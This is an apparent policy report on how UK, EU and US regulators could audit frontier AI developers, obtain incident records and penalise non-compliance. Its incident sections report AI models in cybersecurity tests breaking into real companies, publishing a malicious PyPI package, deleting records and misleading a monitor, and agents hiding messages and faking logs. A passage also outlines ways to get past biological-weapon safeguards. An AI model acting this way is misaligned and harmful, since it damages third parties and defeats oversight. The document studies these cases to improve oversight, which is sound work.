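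In July, Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) describes the first step as gathering evidence with formal powers, which Ofcom expected to take at least three months. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026), published in August, lists skilled persons' reports among its tools but gives no example of one. Ofcom may have commissioned a report without making it public, because the law restricts what it can disclose about the companies it regulates.

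Ofcom can choose whether to obtain a skilled person's report in every case but one. Section 122 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires a report before Ofcom issues a notice under section 121, which can order a service to use approved technology against terrorism or child sexual abuse content, or to develop technology against child sexual abuse content. Ofcom must appoint the expert itself, and the report advises on whether to issue the notice and what to put in it. The company receives the final report with a warning notice, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*.

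These reports have been slow to arrive because the rest of the system was not ready. Ofcom (2026) told Parliament in February that it could not yet issue such notices because the government first had to approve minimum standards of accuracy for the technology. Ofcom's advice on those standards, published in May, supported accrediting detection tools through audits and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An overseer of frontier AI would have good reason to require independent testing, since much of the concern is about results that only the developer has produced.

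### The version used in banking

Section 104 closely resembles section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses to investigate banks, insurers and other firms. Under both sections, either the regulator or the firm can appoint the skilled person, the regulator sets the scope and the firm pays. The FCA's experience gives some idea of what Ofcom could expect.

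The FCA commissioned 31 skilled-person reports in the year to March 2026, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. The regulated firm appointed the expert in 26 cases, and 11 skilled-person firms did all the work. Twelve reports were on financial crime, and only one was on technology and information management.

The FCA also completed 19 reviews that year, at an average cost of £2.5 million, but costs varied widely. Three of the reviews concerned insurance businesses and cost £624,784 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). That is an average of about £208,000, compared with about £2.9 million for the other 16.

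The quality of the reports is harder to judge. The FCA's yearly figures cover their number, subjects and cost but not their quality, and the reports themselves normally stay confidential. The best-known exception concerns the Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of small businesses in financial difficulty. The FCA appointed the consultancy Promontory in January 2014 and received its final report, which found widespread inappropriate treatment of customers, in September 2016. The full text was not public until a parliamentary committee published it in February 2018.

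That report shows that a skilled person can seriously criticise the company paying for the work. But it took more than two and a half years, and in that time a frontier developer would probably replace the model under review several times. Ofcom would need to set a narrow question and a short deadline.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the work. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer questions, and avoid interfering with the audit.

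The auditor cannot sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before or after the audit. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It must have proven technical competence and expertise in risk management.

The Commission's detailed rules require "reasonable assurance", an accounting term meaning that the auditor has done enough work to be highly confident in a conclusion, but not certain. Under a lower standard, limited assurance, the auditor would only have to report that it saw nothing to suggest a problem. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the overall opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

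Companies published the first round of reports in late 2024. The auditors, mostly large accounting and consulting firms, found that the platforms met most of the duties tested. But one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative, and several services, including X, received a negative overall opinion. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports left some of the most disputed questions unanswered.

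Critics often object that auditors check companies against benchmarks the companies wrote themselves. The Act uses broad terms, such as "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risk. Before the audit, the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. Suppose a platform sets itself a benchmark of answering 90% of complaints within a week. The auditor can take a sample, find that the platform answered 93% within a week, and report that it complied, without asking whether a week is too long.

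Auditors can reasonably argue that they need something measurable to test and have no authority to write the law. A written benchmark also helps the Commission, which receives the full report and can decide that the benchmark is too low. But this leaves the most important part of the assessment, judging whether the benchmark is high enough, to someone other than the auditor. For social media, the Commission can draw on years of outside research on good practice, but there is much less of it for frontier models.

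### Appointing experts under the AI Act

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission can invite experts to apply and keep a standing list of those it selects, so it does not need a new competition for each case. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly or hire experts through public procurement.

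Article 3 of the regulation is more specific about conflicts of interest than Ofcom's guidance. The Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the developer, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Experts must declare their interests and maintain proper security measures throughout the appointment.

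The developer can object to the choice of expert, but it cannot easily use an objection to delay or stop the evaluation. An objection can end the appointment only if the developer "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. The Commission can also end an appointment if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

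### The Illinois audits and a more ambitious proposal

Illinois has chosen an approach closer to the Digital Services Act, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes the similarity. The law applies its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this.

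The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must hand over all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. Before it was enacted, the bill barred any financial interest between the two beyond the audit fee, which could not depend on the findings (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

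The Illinois audit could have the same weakness as the European one. The auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and much of what the developer must comply with is a safety framework it wrote itself. If the framework promises a test before every release, the auditor can find out whether the company ran it, but might have no basis for objecting that the test was too easy. The audit is still an improvement on publication alone, because at present outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its promises.

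| | Skilled person, UK | Yearly audit, Digital Services Act | Commission's expert, AI Act | Yearly audit, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Possible failure, or risk of failure, to meet a listed duty | Every year | Documents are insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk | Every year from 2028 |
| Who chooses the expert | Ofcom, or the company with Ofcom's approval | The platform | The Commission | The developer |
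| Who pays the expert | The company | The platform | Apparently the Commission, as it makes the appointment | The developer |
| Main question | Set by Ofcom | Did the platform meet its duties and commitments? | Does the developer comply, or does the model pose a systemic risk? | Did the developer substantially comply? |
| Access | Whatever assistance the expert reasonably requires | Relevant data and premises | Up to the access that employees have, or more | Materials the auditor reasonably needs |

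In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system for auditing AI companies that would go further than any of these. They describe four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They would make the lowest level a baseline for frontier developers and have the leading companies move to the next one soon. This would solve part of the benchmark problem by showing readers how much checking lies behind a positive opinion. A regulator would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

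### Finding experts who are independent

The Illinois audits are likely to cover few companies, perhaps fewer than ten, so auditors will not need a large workforce, but they will need people who understand frontier models well enough to notice when a company's tests are poor. In the summer of 2026, MultiState calculated in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that about a year and a half remained to build this expertise.

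Accounting firms know how to sample records, document their work and deal with a client that dislikes the findings. But they may lack the technical skills, and they are often customers or business partners of AI companies. For example, Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. The Commission would have to consider such contracts before appointing a firm to evaluate Anthropic's models or, arguably, a competitor's.

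Specialist testing organisations know the models well, often because developers have given them early access. An organisation that publishes harsh findings about a developer might worry about losing access to its next model, even if it takes no money from the company. Banning testers with past dealings with any developer would exclude many of the most experienced ones. It seems better to allow some past dealings, disclose them publicly, and have the regulator appoint the tester, so that the tester's next job does not depend on pleasing the company it has just examined.

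Ofcom could also use the UK's AI Security Institute, since a skilled person can be an organisation. It has the expertise and does not sell anything to the developers. But its voluntary testing depends on their cooperation, and a compulsory report could damage that relationship. The institute is also part of a government department, so Ofcom, which is independent of ministers, might prefer to hire similar specialists from elsewhere.

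### Checking a claim about biological weapons

Suppose the developer of an AI search service says that its safeguards block at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. It tested the service with 1,000 questions, and the service refused or gave a harmless answer to 960 of them. An auditor who accepted the developer's benchmark would confirm the claim, because 96% is above the target.

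A skilled person should find out which questions matter, for example by putting the same 1,000 questions to a version of the model without safeguards and having biologists grade the answers. Suppose this version gives dangerous help on only 200 questions, because the rest are too easy to be useful or too hard for the model. If the 40 answers that got past the safeguards were all to those 200 questions, the safeguards blocked 160 out of 200, or 80%, and the developer's figure, though accurate, made them look much better than they were.

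The expert would then try to defeat the safeguards, since a determined attacker would try more than the questions on the developer's list. The expert could split a request into innocent-looking parts, translate it, or disguise it as work on a vaccine. The report should state how many hours this took and whether one method worked on many questions. If an expert can find an attack in two days that works on almost every question, the safeguards have a serious weakness, even if they stop nearly every harmful request made directly.

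The expert would also need to check that the safeguards are switched on. The developer may have exempted some research customers from the biology filter, or left an older model available without it. Checking this would require a list of every route to the model and every exemption, and the expert could send a few test questions through each. The expert could also use test accounts to measure how long the company takes to notice someone who keeps asking such questions.

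The following would be a reasonable specification for this work.

| Requirement | What the assignment needs |
|---|---|
| Skills | Two biologists with relevant laboratory experience, two people who specialise in defeating safeguards, a machine-learning engineer, a statistician, a security specialist and a lead author |
| Access | The public service, a version without safeguards, the filter's score for each request, records of exemptions, and the ability to repeat tests after a fix |
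| Time | Twelve weeks: two to design the tests, six to run them, two to grade the answers, and two to write the report and check facts with the company |
| Independence | No recent paid work on these safeguards, no financial stake in the developer or its competitors, and a fee that does not depend on the findings |
| Security | A secure place to keep dangerous answers, and a public version of the report that leaves them out |

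The biologists should grade the answers without knowing which version of the model produced them. Their judgement matters because someone without laboratory experience may not be able to tell a method that would work from one that only sounds convincing. Grading the answers would not require anyone to make anything dangerous.

Eight people working full-time for 12 weeks would work 480 days in total. At an assumed £1,500 a day, their time would cost £720,000, excluding computing and secure premises. That is well below the average cost of an FCA review and small for a frontier developer, so cost should not be a serious objection.

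The Commission's expert would have the strongest claim to an unprotected version of the model, because employee-level access should include such a version if staff use one. A skilled person would have to argue that it counts as assistance they reasonably require. In Illinois, the auditor has a right to "materials", which describes documents and test records better than a working model.

### If no duty covers the risk

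For the search service, Ofcom could probably justify the report. Under the Act, terrorism content includes material that amounts to an offence about information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The provider must assess and reduce the risk of people finding illegal content through its service. If the provider's risk assessment relied on the 96% figure, Ofcom would have grounds to suspect the assessment was inadequate, even if nobody had yet found an illegal answer.

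The expert's brief would still have to be narrower than an overseer of frontier AI would want, because much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon also has legitimate uses. If a model helped a student solve a problem with growing a virus, its answer might not amount to a terrorism offence, even if the same advice would be valuable to an attacker. The report could cover the search service's safeguards against illegal content, but Ofcom would find it hard to justify a full study of how much the model improves a novice's ability to work with dangerous organisms.

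Suppose the developer offers the same model only as a standalone chatbot, with none of the features that would bring it within the Act. Unless ministers use their new power to extend the Act, the developer owes none of the duties listed in section 104, so it cannot be at risk of breaching them. Ofcom would then have no power to appoint a skilled person, even if it had convincing evidence that the chatbot gives practical help with biological weapons. The same is true of a model the developer uses only in-house.

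Ofcom could instead investigate a regulated service that uses the same model. The developer would then have to assist the expert as a supplier, and the expert might learn a good deal about the model's safeguards in general. But the service might use its own filters or a different version of the model, and an expert who spent most of the time on the developer's other products would be going beyond the matters in Ofcom's notice. If no regulated service used the model, Ofcom could only ask the developer to agree to an independent review.

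## Obtaining incident records

An official has to know roughly what to look into before using an information notice, an expert or an inspector, but the company may be the only one that knows an incident has happened. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but days passed before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that nobody in government can say how often such incidents have happened at developers that did not disclose them.

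Overseeing incidents depends on a duty for companies to report them without being asked. Ofcom could partly replicate such a duty with an information notice that required a company to list its incidents every quarter. But the notice could cover only incidents relevant to online safety, and Ofcom might not learn of an incident until three months after it happened.

### What online safety law already provides

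Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to an incident-reporting duty. A hosting service that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities. If a user planned a bombing in conversations with a chatbot, Article 18 could require the provider to report it, provided the chatbot counted as a hosting service. Article 18 would not cover the theft of model weights or a break-in at a software company unless it threatened someone's life or safety. Reports go to law enforcement, so the European Commission might never see them.

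Section 66 of the UK's Online Safety Act provides for regulated services to report to the National Crime Agency any child sexual abuse material they detect. This would cover an abusive image that someone made with Grok and posted on X. The agency needs to know about the image, the account and any child at risk, whereas a body overseeing AI would want to know why the model produced the image and how many similar requests had succeeded.

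Two other British powers apply after a child has died. Under section 101, Ofcom can use a coroner information notice to obtain information about the child's use of a service. If the service was a regulated chatbot, this could include the chatbot's messages to the child. The second power, a data preservation notice, prevents the evidence from being lost in the meantime. According to Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) on these notices, since 30 September 2025 Ofcom has had to send them to relevant regulated services once a coroner supplies certain details of the death. It can also send them to some other companies.

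Preservation notices, which let a regulator secure records first and decide later what to ask for, would suit AI incidents well because logs may disappear before anyone understands what happened. But Ofcom can issue them only when a child has died. It could not issue one if a chatbot encouraged an adult's suicide, or if a model attacked a hospital's computers.

Once it has opened an investigation into a regulated provider, Ofcom can also use section 106 to compel interviews with the provider's current and former officers and employees. They may know things that nobody wrote down, such as who saw an early warning and ignored it. In the Grok case, Ofcom could interview whoever at X approved the image feature. But it could not interview the staff of a developer whose model never reaches a regulated service.

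### Reporting duties written for AI models

The AI laws require developers to report some incidents without waiting for a question, but their definitions differ.

| Law or code | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
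| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, which nearly always involve death, injury or catastrophic damage | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

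Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These later reports help because a company rarely understands the cause in the first week.

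*California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a weapon of mass destruction or an autonomous cyberattack. The fourth, which does not require any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

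If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York has the same rule, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives a definition that is otherwise close to California's. Illinois has also legislated on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

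The fourth category makes the OpenAI case less clear than it first seemed. Mission Local reported that a California official told state legislators on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED reported that SB 53 covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Later in August, outside investigators reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. California could reasonably argue that this was deception to defeat monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the incident did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 does not specify how to measure that risk.

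### Reports from employees

If a company does not report an incident, an employee may still do so. California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

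*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed which employees it protects. For example, an engineer who maintains the company's servers might notice strange outgoing traffic but not be covered, because they have no responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law. These could include a large developer breaking its own safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. The general law helps less when an event is alarming but the company can lawfully conceal it.

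EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a confidential channel for reports. The law also protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, such as an outside firm that runs the tests. In the UK, an employee who reports to a regulator generally has to choose one that the government has listed for that subject, so a report to Ofcom about a model's hacking ability could face a restriction similar to the purpose limit.

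### The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's incidents show how these rules would work in practice. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own test records for something similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, did have it because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

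In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It identified the system as real each time but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a piece of software that did not exist. It wrote a malicious program with that name and published it on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real.

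Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day, contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its report on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic had missed it in its first search, which covered 141,006 test runs, and found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an AI evaluation non-profit that had agreed to investigate.

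Anthropic also changed its explanation in the September report. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way to justify continuing. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model still attacked. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July.

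An overseer with only the July report would therefore have had an incomplete account of the harm and a doubtful account of the cause. They would have needed the underlying records to check either.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts of all seven runs | What each model did, and when it noticed signs that its target was real |
| Network logs | Which outside systems it reached and what data left, without relying on the model's account |
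| Test configuration and prompts | How the internet connection came to be open, and which targets the model could attack |
| Messages between Anthropic and Irregular | How the misunderstanding arose, and whether anyone noticed a problem before July |
| The search method and its results | Why the first search missed an incident, and whether others could remain |
| The exact model versions | Whether the model would do it again if an outsider reran the test |

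The network logs are important because a model's account may be wrong. Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that one kind of automated monitor would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning misled the monitor too. Because OpenAI's agents falsified activity logs, an investigator would also want at least one set of logs that the model could not edit.

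Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff can share confidential information with it. The investigation of OpenAI was more restricted. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the outside researchers to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May, and that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A company can set terms like these when it grants access voluntarily.

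### Which law required a report

California's SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report the incidents, and Mission Local reports that the law did not cover them. The published accounts describe no deaths or injuries and nothing near $1 billion in damage. Nobody stole the weights, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. New York's law was not yet in force and probably would not have required a report either. If both laws had applied, counting from 24 July, Anthropic would have had until 8 August to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's 72-hour limit would have ended on 27 July, the day Anthropic contacted the companies.

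The EU has a better claim. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 broke into real systems, and Anthropic has signed the Code of Practice. If these were serious cybersecurity breaches, the Code called for a first report to the AI Office within five days, by 29 July. Under the AI Act itself, the Commission could argue that taking user data and deleting records caused serious harm to property or breached data protection rights. Anthropic could reply that the harm was too small, or that the Act does not apply to models in pre-release tests. The second argument would be strongest for the research model, which Anthropic does not plan to release. The July report names Irregular, PyPI and the affected organisations among those Anthropic notified, but no public authority.

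The online safety laws would not have required anyone to report the incidents. Article 18 did not apply because no one's life was at risk, and the incidents did not involve illegal content on a regulated service. EU data protection law might have required a hacked company to notify its own regulator within 72 hours of learning that it had lost personal data. But the two companies Anthropic had reached by 30 July did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

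All the deadlines share a weakness, which is that they start only when the developer finds out about the incident. If SB 53 had covered the January break-in, a report in August could have been on time, and a company that never searched its records might never have had to report. New York's wording is slightly stricter, since the clock can start before the company formally decides that an incident has occurred, but a developer could still say that it had not "learned" the facts in a transcript nobody had read. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. A duty to report incidents therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor for them.

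### Whether to require reports of near misses

A near miss can reveal the same fault as a disaster. One firm built the environments in which all four of Anthropic's incidents took place. If someone had noticed and reported the January break-in when it happened, a regulator might have told that firm's other customers to check their internet settings before the April tests.

New York nearly adopted a wider rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered some events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls. The final law dropped this approach. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

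Developers fairly object that a duty to report every near miss would penalize the companies that test most, because safety tests are designed to make models misbehave. It could also overwhelm the regulator with reports. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report every time an AI company has a security problem.

Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Reporting all of those would be useless, but when Anthropic used Claude to review them, it found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. A duty to report whenever a model gets into somebody else's system without permission would therefore have produced a manageable number of reports, without requiring the company to report failed escape attempts. Those could go into a quarterly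 summary, with a faster report if they suddenly became more common.

The regulator would still need people to read the incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks. Some reports written to a short deadline will also turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic's first explanation did. California and New York let developers amend their reports but do not require them to, so the EU Code's compulsory updates seem better.

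A wider duty now has some support, even from the industry. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state government recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*), but the expansion is not yet law.

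### How long to keep the logs

Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because it had kept the transcripts. The company says it generally stores records of its benchmark tests, but SB 53 contains no general duty to do so. The law's five-year retention rule covers only passages that a developer has redacted from published documents. The EU Code requires signatories to keep the information they gather about a serious incident for five years, but this does not help if the company deletes the original logs before anyone realises there was an incident.

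Storing the transcripts would cost a frontier developer little. At an assumed average of one megabyte each, 481 million of them would take up about 480 terabytes. Privacy is a stronger argument against keeping them, because logs of public chatbots contain people's private conversations. Lawmakers could address this by requiring long retention only for transcripts of tests and internal use, which rarely involve customers' conversations. Security is also a concern, since the transcripts may include stolen passwords and working attacks. The company could remove the passwords and restrict access to the rest, as long as investigators could still see the original sequence of events.

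The retention period has to be longer than the time it takes to discover a problem. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, those from the January incident, and perhaps from the earliest April runs, would have been gone by the time anyone looked. A year would have been enough in this case. The developer should also keep the exact model version for as long as the logs, because without it nobody could repeat the experiments that changed Anthropic's explanation.

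## Dealing with refusal, wrong answers, secrecy and delay

The powers described so far work only if companies answer, and answer accurately. Ofcom, the European Commission and eSafety can all punish a company that does not. The possible penalties vary widely, and a company with good lawyers may be able to delay them until it has replaced the model the regulator asked about.

### From a missed deadline to a fine

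Before Ofcom can fine a company for missing a deadline, it must send a provisional notice under section 130 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* that gives its reasons for believing there has been a breach and the size of any penalty it proposes. The company can respond with evidence. If Ofcom still thinks there was a breach, it can issue a confirmation decision that imposes a penalty, orders the company to put things right, or both. When the breach concerns an information notice, Ofcom can order the company to answer immediately and charge a daily penalty if it doesn't. It can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied one would be in contempt of court.

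This procedure applies to anyone who receives an information notice or has to help a skilled person, so Ofcom could fine a developer that supplies a regulated service but does not run one. It is less clear whether Ofcom could order that developer to produce the answers. Section 133(3) limits the steps a confirmation decision can require to those relating to the design or operation of a regulated service, and the developer could argue that answering questions is neither. Ofcom could reply that the same section provides for orders to comply with information notices, which would make little sense if Ofcom could not issue such orders.

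Ofcom's *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information under Section 100* (2025), sent to the message board 4chan, lists the failures that are also crimes. A provider of a regulated service commits an offence if it fails to comply, unless it could not reasonably have complied in time and has since done everything reasonable to do so. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives Ofcom false information, destroys or alters information it requires, or deliberately encrypts that information so that Ofcom cannot understand it faces up to two years in prison. Ofcom can also require a provider to name a senior manager responsible for its answers, and that manager may be personally liable for some of these offences.

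### Companies that ignored Ofcom

4chan is the best-known example of a service ignoring information requests. Ofcom opened an investigation on 10 June 2025, partly because 4chan had not answered an earlier request for its risk assessment. Six days later, Ofcom asked for the site's worldwide revenue, which it needed to calculate a penalty, and allowed 15 days for a reply. 4chan answered neither request, and on 13 October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000 for this, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, for a maximum of £26,000.

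In 2026, Ofcom fined 4chan a total of £520,000 over its age checks, risk assessment and terms of service (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). When Ofcom renewed its demand for the money, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

Ofcom's other fines for not answering information requests have also been small. It fined AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, £1 million for lacking robust age checks and £50,000 for not answering requests, according to Inforrm's *Law and media round up 8 December 2025* (2025). In September 2026, it fined another pornography provider £700,000 for the same age-check failure and £30,000 for ignoring a request (Ofcom, 2026). A frontier developer with revenue of £20 billion a year earns £50,000 in less than 80 seconds. Ofcom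 would presumably fine such a company much more, but it has not yet had to.

Most of the fines remain unpaid. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports that by 6 October Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000. The letter does not name them, but they cannot include 4chan, AVS Group or the provider fined in September, because each owed more than £135,000.

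Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, because they usually have assets in the UK that bailiffs can seize. Most of the companies fined so far are small and based abroad. Ofcom can also ask a court to cut off a service's payments or advertising, or to block access to it. It cannot do this over an unpaid fine alone, but a provider that keeps ignoring an information notice is still breaching an enforceable duty, which could in principle justify an order if the risk of harm were serious enough. A developer with millions of British users would have much more to fear from such an order than from any fine Ofcom has imposed for ignoring a notice.

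### Answers that turn out to be wrong

Ofcom imposed its two best-known penalties for inaccurate answers under earlier UK rules for video-sharing platforms. In July 2024, it fined TikTok £1.875 million for giving wrong figures on the use of parental controls. In March 2025, it fined Fenix, the owner of OnlyFans, £1.05 million. Fenix had said its age-estimation system asked anyone who looked younger than 23 for further proof, when the actual setting was 20.

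In both cases, the company found the mistake and told Ofcom, which might not have discovered it otherwise. An AI developer could easily make the same kind of mistake. For example, it might report that its biology filter blocks any request scoring above 0.7 when, months earlier, an engineer had raised the threshold to 0.9. Ofcom should therefore ask for the configuration file and its change history as well as a description of the filter.

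The European Commission has imposed a much larger penalty for a misleading answer, though under merger law. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission later found that Facebook's staff had known this was possible, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million. Regulators find it particularly hard to check claims that something is technically impossible, and AI developers could make many such claims, for instance that they cannot trace where a piece of training data came from.

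### X's disputes with Australia and the EU

In February 2023, eSafety sent Twitter a transparency notice about child sexual exploitation material. Twitter merged into X Corp the following month. eSafety found that some answers were missing or incomplete and imposed a penalty of A$610,500, which X did not pay. X argued that it had no duty to answer because Twitter, the company named in the notice, no longer existed. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, as did an appeal court in July 2025. By then, 29 months after the notice, no court had decided what penalty X should pay.

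The courts held that under the law of Nevada, where the two companies merged, X had inherited Twitter's obligations. This precedent is useful because AI companies also merge and restructure. However, a regulator could still face a long dispute if a company transferred a model to a new subsidiary without merging with it.

eSafety has also penalised lateness. It asked Telegram in March 2024 how it dealt with terrorist and child abuse material, and the answers came about five months after the deadline. In February 2025 eSafety imposed a penalty of A$957,780, which Telegram said it would appeal.

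The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 in its first decision finding a breach of the Digital Services Act. Of that, €40 million was for X's treatment of researchers, and the rest was for its blue ticks and advertising archive. The Act entitles qualifying researchers to data that is already public on a very large platform, but X's terms banned them from collecting it automatically, and its application process had unnecessary obstacles. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

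The case against X shows that the Commission will impose a substantial fine for blocking access to data. However, the data was public posts, which are far less sensitive than a model's weights or unpublished test results, and the case did not concern X's answers to the Commission's own questions.

### The maximum penalties for one developer

The table compares the maximum penalty each regulator could impose on a hypothetical developer that refused to answer or gave false information. The developer has worldwide revenue of £20 billion a year, including £1 billion from an AI search service covered by the UK Act.

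| Law | Maximum penalty | For this developer |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | £100 million |
| Digital Services Act, wrong or missing information | 1% of worldwide turnover | £200 million |
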